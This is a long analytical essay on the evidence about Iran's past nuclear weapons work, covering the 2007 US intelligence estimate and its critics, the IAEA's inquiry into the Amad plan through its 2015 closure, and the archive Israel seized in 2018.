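Even after the reforms, the near-final draft that reached Fingar in early June 2007 made essentially the same judgments as in 2005, and it needed only the agency heads' approval. But a long effort to collect more intelligence on Iran had begun to produce results in the first half of that year, and the council stopped the process to evaluate them. Fingar later said that the new material covered a wide range of nuclear activities and intentions and did not come from a single source or document. Iran Watch's *U.S.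 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran Concludes that Iran's Nuclear Weapon Effort* dates the evidence from 2004 onwards, beginning with a set of Iranian drawings and ending with intercepted calls between military commanders.

The team then checked the new reports against the old evidence and reexamined the old conclusions in light of them. It was particularly worried that Iran had planted the information. Three separate teams ran counterintelligence checks and, according to Fingar, all concluded that it was not orchestrated disinformation. The drafters added an annex of alternative explanations for the new information, and Fingar had his standards staff review the draft independently. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with about 1,500 source notes. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told Treverton that he had kept Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the officer in charge of the estimate, in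 his office for several afternoons and told them to prove their case.

Not everyone was reassured. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a list of objections published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes an unnamed British official who suspected that Iranians knew their telephones were tapped and lied on them. Phillips also cites reports that the agencies had relied heavily on a defector from the Revolutionary Guards who might have been a double agent. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because the evidence is secret. The theory has an awkward implication, though. According to Hadley, the new intelligence also gave the agencies high confidence that the secret weapons program had existed. Iran has always denied that, so a deception would have required it to help prove its worst offense in order to persuade Washington that the offense was over. That might have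 been a good bargain for Iran, but it would have been a strange and risky one. (The archive that Israel later seized allows a separate check on the halt.)

### The release

The agencies wrote the summary for officials, not the public. In October 2007 Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, had made it policy to keep key judgments secret. In November, in remarks quoted in Best (2007), *Intelligence Estimates*, he explained that he did not want young analysts writing with a political debate in mind. The agency heads met on November 27 and first decided not to release anything. They then put the halt in the first sentence, because it was the biggest change from earlier estimates and their new standards called for drawing attention to changed assessments. This was a sensible opening for officials who already knew all about Natanz.

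Bush heard the findings the next day and decided over the weekend to publish them. Both he and Vice President Cheney expected a leak. Administration officials had also spent two years repeating the 2005 judgment in public, and Congress was bound to compare it with the new one. Hadley told Treverton that he could not rewrite the summary for a general audience, because members of Congress would have the secret version and would accuse him of manipulation. He called the affair "a Greek tragedy", though it was perhaps less inevitable than that suggests. Best points out that the act requiring the estimate also asked for an unclassified summary, as far as the protection of sources allowed, so the drafters had reason to expect a public audience from the beginning.

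On December 3, Hadley told reporters that the estimate was on balance "good news", saying it showed that the worry about Iran had been justified and that pressure had worked. Reporters asked why Bush had talked about World War III in October. Hadley replied that the agencies had at first told the president only that they had new information and needed time to evaluate it, and that they had not reached their final judgments until the previous Tuesday. When asked whether Bush already knew there was new information when he made the remark, Hadley said he would have to look.

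Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a "great victory". Bush later wrote that the momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. Zalmay Khalilzad, the US ambassador to the United Nations, called the report "a goal against ourselves", according to Richter (2007), in *IRAN*. The British government's spokesman took Hadley's line, saying that the report confirmed that the concern was right and that sanctions and pressure had had some effect, as quoted in Iran Watch's *Briefing From the Prime Minister's Spokesperson on the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate* (2007). But the United States could not easily ask other governments for more pressure while announcing that the weapons program they feared had stopped four years earlier.

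Many people also saw the release as an attempt by the agencies to prevent a war. Fingar (2009) complained in *Reducing Uncertainty*, a lecture at Stanford, that the White House had ordered the publication and then declined to take responsibility for ordering it. He said commentators on the left and right had praised or denounced him for preventing an attack on Iran.

### The narrow definition

John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, was among the first to object. In *The Flaws in the Iran Report*, Bolton (2007) argued that the wording of the agencies' headline finding guaranteed that people would misread the rest. He considered the line between military and civilian programs artificial, because enrichment serves both, and thought the civilian program had always posed the main risk of breakout. In *Misreading the Iran Report*, Kissinger added that the agencies had put their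 definition of the weapons program in a footnote and then kept referring to a halt of that program without repeating the definition. James Schlesinger, a former CIA director quoted by Phillips, said the estimate "defines away" the main cause of international alarm.

Some of this criticism was unfair. The agencies did not accept, as Phillips claimed they did, that enrichment was purely civil. They called it "at least partly civil" and gave it as an example of work that Iran could apply to weapons. They also estimated when enrichment might produce enough material for a bomb. On the day of the release, Hadley repeatedly called fissile material "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that takes longest. Fingar says the full estimate covered centrifuges at length.

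But the critics were right about the summary, which was all that the public could read. As Treverton points out, the agencies never stated in it that how soon Iran could have a bomb would depend on its supply of fissile material. Fingar told his interviewer that he would have kept the judgments but changed the framing, so that readers first learned that a bomb needs fissile material, that Iran was still working to produce it, and that only the work on the device had stopped. In February 2008 McConnell told the Senate that he, too, would change how the summary described the program. He did not offer to change the findings, although Iran Watch interprets his statement as distancing himself from them.

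Hadley later suggested that the agencies instead draw a pie chart of everything the president needed to know, with each slice sized by its importance and marked to show how much they knew about it. The slice for weaponization would have been significant, but smaller than the one for enrichment. Treverton thinks the chart would have shown clearly that the agencies were more confident about weaponization, the less important of the two.

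That ranking made more sense in 2007 than in the years that followed. Dennis Ross, a former US diplomat whom Best quotes, wrote that weaponizing fissile material was "neither particularly difficult nor expensive" compared with producing it. Squassoni reports a common assumption that weaponization would take six months. While Iran had almost no highly enriched uranium, the critics could reasonably treat work on the device as a minor concern. By 2022, breakout time had fallen to weeks, and the state of that work mattered much more than the critics had allowed.

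### Why Iran stopped, and whether it would start again

The agencies had high confidence that Iran had stopped mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed. Kissinger thought it more plausible that Iran had stopped because the United States had occupied Afghanistan and was about to invade Iraq, both neighbors of Iran, and had justified the Iraq war by the need to remove weapons of mass destruction. Phillips agreed that the threat of American force was the chief pressure on Iran in 2003, since the Security Council had not yet imposed any sanctions.

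Kissinger dated the halt to February 2003, before the invasion, while the agencies put it in the fall. The later date, if anything, helps his argument, because Saddam Hussein had been overthrown by then. The agencies didn't mention fear of an invasion, but their phrase is broad enough to include it. Best also raises the possibility that Iran's leaders believed, as the Americans did, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and saw less need for their own once it turned out that Iraq had none.

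These explanations lead to different predictions. If exposure had stopped the program, inspections and diplomacy might keep it stopped. If the American army had stopped it, Iran might resume once that army was tied down, as it was by 2007. If Iran had stopped because its rival was gone, outside pressure may have had little to do with it. The classified text may have included good evidence of the Iranians' motives, but the summary offers none, so its readers could not check a high-confidence claim about why a small, secretive group stopped the program.

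Kissinger and Phillips also accused the agencies of making policy. The agencies had written that a mix of threats and opportunities "might" persuade Tehran to extend the halt, and that only an Iranian political decision would plausibly keep Iran from nuclear weapons in the end. Phillips took this to mean that force would not work, and the second statement is hard to read any other way. Fingar did want to influence officials broadly. He said the intended message was that officials had limited time but seemed to have a diplomatic option, whereas the agencies had previously seen "no chance" of deterring Iran. He remembered the contrast as sharper than it was, because the agencies had written in 2005 that Iran was not immovable. Still, estimating how a foreign government would respond to pressure is part of an analyst's job, and Hadley willingly read the passage aloud as support for the president's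 existing policy.

Kissinger's more interesting suggestion was that Iran had reordered the work of its weapons program rather than halted it. It could enrich uranium openly, under a civilian label, and "phase in the warhead" when it had enough material. He complained that the agencies had not examined this theory, but it is consistent with their admission that Tehran might already have set criteria for restarting the program. In 2007, an Iran preparing for breakout under a settled plan of this kind would have looked much the same as one that was hedging while it waited to decide.

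Phillips thought Iran might have stopped because it already had a suitable weapon design, but later IAEA reports have indicated that Iran still lacked a viable one.

### Slow detection and the missiles

The agencies learned only in 2007 that Iran had halted the program in 2003. Treverton records the obvious objection: if they needed four years to notice the halt, how long would they need to notice a restart? They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007, and according to Treverton the council was not sure it would detect a restart quickly. Hadley pointed out that Iran was one of the hardest targets for intelligence.

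This was a more serious problem than the wording of the summary, because rewriting the first sentence could not have fixed it. Waiting to act until intelligence showed that Iran had resumed weaponization would have meant relying on a warning that the agencies could not promise. Kissinger asked whether governments that called an Iranian bomb unacceptable meant to wait for warheads, and whether there would be time to act by then.

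Another complaint was that the summary leaves out ballistic missiles. Phillips argued that missiles with such range and poor accuracy make little military sense without nuclear warheads. Fingar replied that the full estimate covered them, and Hadley had raised them himself at the briefing. The omission does not affect the finding about 2003. Iran was openly developing missiles both before and after the weapons work stopped, so missile development is poor evidence of whether the weapons work was under way at a given time.

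### The reaffirmations

US intelligence officials continued to support the finding after the argument over it had ended. In January 2010 General Ronald Burgess, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Voice of America that the estimate's bottom line still held and that there was no sign that Iran's government had decided to go ahead with a weapon. "We don't know what we don't know", he added. James Clapper gave Congress much the same assessment in 2011 and January 2012. Treverton wrote in 2013 that the agencies had neither retracted nor replaced their main findings, and that new information and further reviews of the old information had tended to confirm them. About twelve years after the estimate, the essay *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* reported that the agencies had re-examined the intelligence several times, with newer information, and that the key findings had held up.

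These confirmations have some value, since the agencies had a strong motive to catch a mistake before Iran tested a bomb. But they are not independent. The agencies were reviewing their own work, Treverton was writing for the CIA, and one of the people responsible for the estimate wrote the later essay. Clapper's statements in 2011 and 2012 were also identical except for small changes in word order. The evidence may have stayed the same, or the agencies may have repeated the earlier wording only because nobody saw a reason to reconsider it.

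### A past decision and a future one

Whether Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003 was what Treverton calls a puzzle, a question that has an answer even if very few people know it. A halt can leave evidence because someone has to order it, engineers lose their projects, and commanders talk about it on the phone. With enough of this evidence, the agencies could reach a firm judgment about a past decision, but they reached it four years after the halt and could not be sure they had seen the whole program.

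Treverton contrasts this with a mystery, where analysis has to begin where information runs out. How Iran would respond to future threats and offers was a mystery. Its leaders may not have known themselves, though if they had secretly agreed on conditions for restarting the program, a well-placed spy might have discovered them. The drafters acknowledged some of this by warning that their ten-year horizon was better suited to judging capabilities than intentions.

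The agencies inferred from Iran's halt to its nuclear weapons work that Tehran's decisions followed "a cost-benefit approach rather than a rush to a weapon", and that the right pressures and incentives might therefore extend the halt. Kissinger objected that a government can weigh costs and benefits and still decide to rush, depending on what it counts as a cost. The agencies were relying on a single decision, which Iran's leaders had made just after the exposure of Natanz and the fall of Baghdad. It showed that they would stop under those conditions, but not what they would do if inspectors left, if an American president abandoned a deal, or if someone bombed their enrichment plants. The agencies did not claim to know this, and wrote that even a decision by Iran to give up nuclear weapons altogether would be "inherently reversible".

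## The IAEA's inquiry into the Amad plan, 2002 to 2015

The American agencies reached their 2007 judgment in secret and published three pages of it. The IAEA was investigating much of the same weapons work, but its inspectors had to put the accusations to Iran, explain their findings to the Board, and stay within a mandate focused on nuclear material. Their final assessment, delivered only in December 2015, broadly agreed with the Americans about 2003 and is detailed enough for outsiders to judge the strength of the evidence on each point.

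### From undeclared uranium to explosives

Tracing uranium that Iran had failed to declare led the inspectors to the weapons work. During that search, between 2003 and early 2006, Iran acknowledged that organizations linked to its Ministry of Defense had taken part in some of the undeclared work. The inspectors were also asking about the Physics Research Centre, which Iran had founded in Tehran in 1989. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006), the center had tried to buy dual-use equipment that could be used to enrich and convert uranium. Its former head told inspectors that he had used his office there to order equipment for a technical university. Iran said the center's purpose had been to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents. By early 2004 Iran had completely cleared the site.

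In 2005 the inspectors saw documents that pointed more directly to a bomb. Iran's centrifuge papers included a 15-page text on turning uranium compounds into metal and casting the metal into hemispheres, a step in making weapon components. Iran said the smuggling network that supplied its centrifuge designs had added the text without being asked. The same year a member state told the agency about a much larger collection of documents, which the agency called the "alleged studies". They described three projects: making "green salt" (a uranium compound partway between ore and enrichment feed), testing high explosives, and redesigning the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to hold a new payload.

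When the agency first described the studies, it wrote that all three projects "could involve nuclear material" (reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA GOV/2006/15*, 2006). The phrase mattered legally because ElBaradei had said that the agency had limited authority over weapons work unless the work was linked to nuclear material. If one program covered the uranium, the explosives and the missile, a document about explosives was also a lead to undeclared uranium, which the inspectors had a clear duty to look for. But as late as May 2008 they could not demonstrate to Iran that the uranium and missile projects were connected. They saw documents establishing the connection only later.

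The Board and the Security Council gave the inspectors further authority. In February 2006 the Board called on Iran to provide access to individuals, purchasing records and certain military-owned workshops. It acknowledged that these measures "extend beyond the formal requirements" of Iran's safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The Security Council later made cooperation mandatory, and in 2010 it reaffirmed that Iran had to give the agency access to all the sites, equipment, people and documents it requested. Iran could fairly say that its safeguards agreement did not require all this, but by then the Security Council's resolutions also bound it.

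By early 2008 the agency and Iran had closed six older questions under a joint work plan, and the alleged studies were the main issue left. World Nuclear News' *Alleged studies now the focus in Iran* reported that the agency's chief concerns were no longer closely related to enrichment or to any actual nuclear material. The agency's usual work was accounting for nuclear material, but it now had to assess letters, slides and engineering drawings.

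### The charge of forgery

The alleged studies ran to more than a thousand pages, most of which Western intelligence services reportedly got from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. When the agency shared some of this material in 2008, Iran replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed that some of the names, places and organizations were real but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated", and it focused on faults of form and format.

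Iran also complained, reasonably, that it had seen only electronic versions, which anyone could have altered, and had received no copies with which to prove a forgery. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the IAEA regretted that it could not hand over copies. It asked Iran instead to say which parts were accurate and which were fabricated. Iran had not done so by September 2008, and it did not discuss the subject substantively for the next three years.

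The agency worked with experts from states that had not supplied the documents to compare the missile payload in the drawings with six possibilities, including chemical and conventional warheads and a satellite. They ruled out every non-nuclear payload that someone might also want to explode in the air. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iranian officials conceded that the information, if true, described a program to develop a nuclear weapon. After that, the dispute about this payload was almost entirely about whether the documents were genuine, rather than what they meant.

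Critics of the agency have cited a letter it received from an unidentified government as one reason for doubt. The agency's copy carried handwritten notes naming people who appear elsewhere in the alleged studies. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said he had shown inspectors the original in January 2008 and that it had no notes. A forger could have added them to tie an innocent letter to a weapons program, but an Iranian official could equally have written them on an office copy. The discrepancy is a good reason to give the letter little weight, but it does not show who wrote the notes.

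Another concerns a document about a high-explosive experiment. Iran objected that nothing in it showed that Iranians had written it or that it was connected to Iran, and *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (Global Issues, 2014) adds that the agency never answered. The inspectors did look for other evidence, and independently confirmed that the explosive design existed and which country it came from. They also established that a foreign expert in the technology had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, partly by asking him. *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) notes that he was reportedly a former Soviet weapons scientist. Iran said he had come to help make tiny industrial diamonds, which also involves explosives. His presence makes it more likely that Iran had the knowledge, but it doesn't show that Iran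 carried out the experiment.

The agency's staff disagreed about how far to rely on such material. Common Dreams (2009) described a "serious conflict" inside the agency over the intelligence documents. ElBaradei told the Board in 2008 that the agency was still trying to establish whether the documents were authentic (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*).

### The 2011 annex and its test of credibility

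ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, was more open about the evidence. His quarterly report of November 2011, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), included an annex that set out the evidence in twelve areas. Amano reported that Iran had carried out activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device", that it had done so under a structured program before the end of 2003, and that some activities might still be going on. The program was the Amad plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who later headed its successor organization.

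Member states had told the agency that senior Iranian officials ordered a rather abrupt halt to the plan in late 2003 because of growing concern about the security situation in Iraq and neighboring countries. Staff reportedly stayed on to record what they had achieved, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces so that little would identify the work. This account is closer to Kissinger's explanation for the halt, fear of the nearby American army, than to the 2007 estimate's emphasis on exposure.

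Amano found the information "overall, credible" because it was consistent, though he did not claim to have proved that any single document was genuine. Reports from different sources agreed about the technical content, the people and organizations involved, and the dates. The sources included the alleged studies, more than ten member states, the agency's own interviews, satellite images and published papers, and Iran itself. The inspectors had also questioned the state that supplied the alleged studies about its forensic work and its underlying sources. They thought it unlikely that anyone had forged so large, detailed and technically connected a body of work.

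Consistency between sources is some evidence that they are accurate, because people who fabricate separately rarely invent the same details. The dimensions of the reported explosive experiment, for example, matched those given to the engineers who were fitting a new payload into the missile. But this reasoning holds only if the sources are independent, and states that share intelligence may all be repeating one original report. RUSI's *Iran's Nuclear Ambitions* attributes the similarities between the annex and the American estimate of 2007 to common sources, and to that extent the annex does not independently confirm the estimate. A competent forger would also have used real names and workshops, so Iran's confirmation of such details is weaker support than it first appears.

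The better evidence was what the inspectors could check themselves, such as the foreign expert's stay in Iran and a satellite image of a building. They could make few such checks for the years after 2003, and Amano acknowledged that the agency understood that period less well. Olli Heinonen, the agency's former head of safeguards, also thought gaps remained despite the detail. Deccan Herald's *UN agency finds signs of nuclear plan in Iran* quotes Soltanieh calling the report "unbalanced, unprofessional and politically motivated".

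### What the agency could settle by 2015

Ten rounds of talks between Iran and the agency from January 2012 to May 2013 produced nothing concrete. In November 2013 they agreed to proceed step by step, and by July 2015 Iran had completed one of the three steps that concerned weapons work. On July 14, the day of the nuclear deal, Amano and Iran's atomic energy chief signed a road-map to resolve all outstanding issues by the end of the year. Iran had a month to explain itself in writing. The agency would then send questions, and the two sides had until mid-October to finish their meetings and visits.

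Amano published the results on December 2 as the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), which covers the same twelve areas as the annex. The table sorts these areas by what the alleged work would show about Iran's purpose and lists those with little or no new information separately.

| Group | Area | Conclusion in December 2015 |
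|---|---|---|
| Organization | Management of the program | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear device |
| Specific to a device | Computer modelling | Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, incompletely |
| Specific to a device | Explosive tests on a mock core | The evidence did not support Iran's account of the Parchin building, but the suspicion stayed unproven |
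| Specific to a device | Uranium components | The agency found no work that it could trace directly to the smuggling network's documents |
| Specific to a device | Neutron source to start the chain reaction | The agency gave no verdict; Iran denied any such work |
| Dual-use | Uranium supply | The agency found no undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late |
| Dual-use | Detonators | Relevant to a nuclear device, with growing civil and conventional military use |
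| Dual-use | Setting off an explosive at many points at once | Relevant to a nuclear device and to a small number of other uses |
| Little or no new information | Purchasing | Nothing new since 2011, and no known attempts to buy weapons-related items after 2007 |
| Little or no new information | Preparing a nuclear test | Nothing new since 2011 |
| Little or no new information | Fitting a payload to a missile | Two workshops named in the documents exist; nothing else new |
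| Little or no new information | Fuzing, arming and firing | Nothing new since 2011 |

The inspectors learned most about work that had uses besides nuclear weapons, and least about some of the work that was unlikely to have any other use. Iran was willing to show them detonators and discuss munitions. On test preparations and the firing system, they had only the allegations they already had in 2011, many of which came from the disputed documents. They visited two of the workshops where Iranians had allegedly made parts for the new missile payload, and found that the workshops' features and capabilities matched the documents. The match shows that whoever wrote the documents knew the workshops, but it does not show what anyone made there.

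Computer modelling was the only area in which the agency concluded outright that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device, rather than on something relevant to one. Member states had supplied reports of calculations on how a compressed bomb core would behave. Iran denied making such calculations and showed the inspectors a doctoral thesis that it said was the basis for some published Iranian papers on neutrons. The inspectors noticed that passages and parameters in those papers resembled the studies they had received from member states. They seem to have counted this as support for the studies, although a forger could have taken the same material from the published papers. When the inspectors asked about modelling explosives, Iran said that the work had conventional military uses that it could not discuss. The inspectors noted that the calculations on the nuclear device were "incomplete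 and fragmented".

The uranium evidence was weak. The agency judged the green salt process technically flawed and much poorer than what Iran already had in its declared program. A forger with limited knowledge could have produced such a design, but so could a small secret team cut off from the country's best uranium chemists. Member states had also reported that the Amad plan had access to kilograms of uranium metal. In 2011 inspectors had measured nearly 20 kilograms less material at a Tehran laboratory than Iran had declared, but they later concluded that the discrepancy was within normal measurement uncertainty. They assessed that any material available to the Amad plan would also have been within that uncertainty. Nuclear accounting can rule out the loss of a large stock, but not of a few kilograms of natural uranium.

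Iran changed its account of its work on setting off explosives at many points at once. In 2008 it told the agency that it did not understand the subject and had done nothing of the kind described. By 2015 it said that it had needed the technology for a conventional weapon since the mid-1990s, and it provided examples. It still denied ever using a spherical arrangement, the one that matters for a bomb core, and the agency could not disprove this. The agency also corrected its own error about the location of the reported 2003 experiment, which it now placed at a site called Marivan, not in the region of that name.

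### The detonators

Iran told the agency in 2008 that it had developed the fast, closely synchronized detonators that an implosion device needs. It said they were for civil and conventional military purposes. Two Iranian researchers had presented papers on them at conferences in 2005. The agency accepted in 2011 that the detonators had other uses, "albeit few", but Iran had not explained what it needed them for.

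In 2014, Iran explained that its Ministry of Defense had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. It said that an industrial group did some preliminary work and that a further effort, which began in 2002, succeeded. This explanation was technically plausible, because detonators of this type are safer than ordinary ones. But it was harder to reconcile with Iran's 2008 statement that it had mastered the technology before 2002.

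The inspectors could check Iran's safety explanation for the detonator program because it implied a record of accidents. On May 20, 2014, Iran gave them a list of five. They found that the accidents did not fit the program's dates and had nothing to do with it. On October 15, 2015, the last day for such work under the road-map, Iran produced a table of six more. Iran said all six were explosive accidents from the right period, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator. The second list was better than the first, but Iran produced it seventeen months later, when it knew what was wrong with the first.

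Iran also said its oil and gas industry had wanted the detonators since about 2007 for devices that cut pipe deep in a borehole. It showed results from a few tests in which several detonators had fired almost simultaneously. Iran said it suspended the project in 2008 because the agency's interest was causing concern, and in 2013 the industry began work on detonators that fire singly. The agency agreed that the oil industry uses such detonators. But a need that arose in 2007 cannot explain why the Ministry of Defense was developing them in 2002, and detonators that fire one at a time do not require the precise timing that had worried the inspectors.

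In 2015 the agency concluded that the detonators have "characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device" and that their civil and conventional military use was "growing", whereas in 2011 it had described "few" other uses. It also noted that Iran had not explained the activities attributed to it between 2000 and 2003. Dual-use items become weaker evidence of intent as more industries adopt them, even for a state that acquired them when they were rare. In this case the inspectors learned more from the timing and the poor accident records than from the detonators themselves.

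### The building at Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex. After a member state alleged that Iran was testing high explosives there, possibly with nuclear material, Iran let inspectors visit twice in 2005. On the November visit they saw nothing unusual, and their samples showed no nuclear material. They later received information about a building they had not asked to see.

According to this information, Iran had installed a large cylindrical chamber at Parchin in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The chamber was meant to contain the blast from explosive experiments, including tests of how a mock bomb core compresses. Satellite images were consistent with the information, and the design matched a chamber in the foreign expert's publications. The building was reportedly in use until late 2003.

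The agency first asked to see the location in February 2012. Over the following years, commercial satellite images appeared to show workers covering the main building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls, and replacing part of its roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Five nearby buildings or structures were demolished, and machines scraped and reshaped the ground over a wide area.

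Inspectors completed their sampling on September 20, 2015, more than three and a half years after the request, under a special arrangement with Iran. The agency said it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had tracked them from there. Amano and his head of safeguards went inside the same day. They saw no chamber, but they saw signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

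Iran said that the building had always been a store for chemicals used in making explosives. The laboratories found none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that long-term storage would have left. They found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In October, Iran disputed the satellite evidence with an aerial photograph of its own. The agency then obtained further images from several sources, which supported the earlier indications that a large cylinder had been there in the summer of 2000.

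The agency concluded that its evidence, including the samples and the images, "does not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building". The samples are the weaker evidence. Renovation thorough enough to remove the residue of explosive tests might also have removed the residue of stored chemicals, so a clean result does not favor either account. The images are stronger evidence against Iran's account. But the presence of a cylinder of roughly the right kind in 2000 does not prove that anyone fired explosives in it, let alone around a mock core, and by 2015 there was no chamber to examine.

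The timing of the renovation is suspicious, though a government might also strip a military building to protect conventional secrets before foreigners see it. The agency said only that the work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. The delay worked for Iran, because the inspectors doubted its explanation but could not prove a different one.

### The overall findings

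Amano concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some uncoordinated activities afterwards. The work "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain relevant skills and capabilities. The agency had no credible indications that such activities took place after 2009, or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to any of them.

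The modelling between 2005 and 2009 is the hardest of these findings to reconcile with the American judgment that the halt had lasted at least several years. Both can be true if the halt ended an organized program but a few people kept doing calculations. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, described Iran's past work in roughly this way when he called the findings consistent with American assessments. The scattered calculations could mean that Iran was hedging by keeping its expertise alive, or that a group of physicists continued because nobody had told them to stop. The agency did not choose between these explanations, and it had little evidence about those years.

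Finding "no credible indications" after 2009 is also weaker than finding that nothing happened, because small groups can do calculations without leaving much for inspectors or spies to find. Amano therefore overstated the report's clarity when he told the Board, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*, that it gave "clear answers" on whether Iran had done such work and whether it was still doing it. The first answer was fairly clear, but the second was less so. In November he had warned that the report would "not be black and white".

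### Closing the file

On December 15, 2015, the 35 members of the Board agreed unanimously to end the inquiry. USIP's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015) reprints the resolution in full. In it, the Board noted the assessment, noted that Iran and the agency had completed the road-map on schedule, and stated that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board did not endorse Iran's account or declare that Iran had answered the questions.

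Iran had made closing the inquiry a condition of the nuclear deal. Ali Shamkhani, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in late November that there was "no possibility" of carrying out the agreement otherwise. The schedule also gave Iran little reason to be frank, because Iran had to submit explanations and hold meetings by certain dates but could meet those requirements with denials. Chin and Lincy, who follow Iran's program for the Wisconsin Project, complained that on most of the twelve issues the agency had merely repeated its evidence from 2011.

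David Albright, a former weapons inspector, and two colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security were harsher in comments collected in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. They compared Iran's cooperation to that of a criminal defendant who keeps denying everything. They thought Iran's weapons work had probably gone much further than the agency reported, and that nobody could regard the investigation as closed.

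Supporters of the deal replied that it did not depend on a confession. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the monitoring was already based on the assumption that Iran was on the threshold of a weapon, and would work whether or not Iran admitted its past weapons work. The US ambassador told the Board that the agency kept its full powers to pursue new information, "in particular any new concerns regarding weaponization". The agency later investigated other undeclared sites, and in 2025 it tied three of them to a structured program that ran until the early 2000s (UN News, 2025).

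Iranian leaders interpreted the decision differently. President Hassan Rouhani said the Board had admitted that Iran had never strayed from its peaceful path. The Board had made no such admission. Ali Larijani, the speaker of parliament, said the agency had found that Iran "did some research" on nuclear weapons, and that every member had the right to do such research. Larijani's defense was more interesting because it moved the dispute from the facts to the law, and the NPT leaves room for his argument by not defining "manufacture".

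Closing the inquiry in 2015 was a defensible trade. Twelve years of questions had produced few Iranian admissions, while the nuclear deal promised limits on uranium that inspectors could measure. But the Board gave up its main way to press Iran about its past work before it knew how much Iran's weapons engineers had learned. This gap in its knowledge became more serious as Iran's breakout time shrank.

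## The seized archive and the uranium traces

By Israel's account, Iran began collecting the Amad plan's records around when the IAEA's Board closed its inquiry in December 2015. Officials indexed them in hundreds of binders and hid them in a plain warehouse in Tehran, in shipping containers on trailers that could be moved immediately. In early 2018, Israeli agents took what Israel estimates was a fifth of the collection. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the seizure on April 30, shortly before the United States left the nuclear deal. That September he publicly identified a second warehouse, where inspectors later found uranium particles that Iran could not explain.

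### What Israel took and who has seen it

Israel took about 55,000 pages of documents and another 55,000 files on CDs, including photographs and videos. It gave full copies to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France, and showed selections to scholars and reporters. Six researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center, including a former CIA officer and a former US nonproliferation official, went to Israel for a briefing in January 2019. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) presents their conclusions. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security also obtained documents and wrote a series of papers on them. *The Iranian Nuclear Archive* (2019), a joint memo by the institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes a "rapidly advancing" weapons effort in the early 2000s.

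The Harvard group acknowledged that Israeli intelligence officers chose what it saw, which included only a few originals. It also acknowledged that none of its six members read Farsi or had expertise in authenticating documents, and that they could not tell whether the archive also held papers that would help Iran's case. They still found the case for the archive's authenticity "convincing" because the documents were extensive and detailed and closely matched the public record.

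This is much the same argument the IAEA made in 2011, and it has the same weakness, because a forger would also start from the public record. Forging an archive of this size would be very hard, but altering a few pages or leaving some out would not. Iran denies that any of the archive is genuine. Its mission to the United Nations called it "laughably absurd" that Iran would leave sensitive files in "some random warehouse".

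Israel blurred the weapon designs in the material it showed the Harvard group. It also arranged with the IAEA that only cleared staff from nuclear-armed states would see them. Some prominent Israelis wanted to put the whole archive online, but the group strongly advised against it because of those designs. This was good advice, but keeping the full archive offline means that outside scholars depend on what Israel chooses to show them and often on its officials' summaries.

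### What the documents add about the plan

Before 2018, the public evidence did not settle whether Iran had intended to build bombs or only to be able to build them. According to the archive, the Amad plan had a budget and official approval to make five 10-kiloton weapons and carry out an underground test. At least one document records approval by a committee. It does not list the members, but Arnold and colleagues say the committee then included President Mohammad Khatami and two men who would later defend the nuclear deal, Hassan Rouhani and Ali Shamkhani. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly knew as well. If the documents are authentic, they supply evidence of the purpose that William Foster's test for "manufacture" requires and that the State Department had to infer in 2005.

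The documents also describe more technical progress than the IAEA had recognized. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had not gone beyond conducting studies and acquiring some skills, which the Harvard group called "not correct". By late 2003 Iran had used foreign designs to develop its own and had settled on one version for production. More than a dozen foreign experts had helped, though no foreign government had. Engineers practiced casting and machining bomb parts in tungsten, apparently because uranium would have left traces.

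Inspectors had inferred only from satellite images that there was a chamber at Parchin. The archive has many photographs of one, and evidence of a second chamber equipped with flash X-rays. Iran had also dug a tunnel there for making uranium metal components, and had bought the equipment but not installed it. Israeli officials said that they and the Americans had known about the tunnel but had not realized it was for nuclear work.

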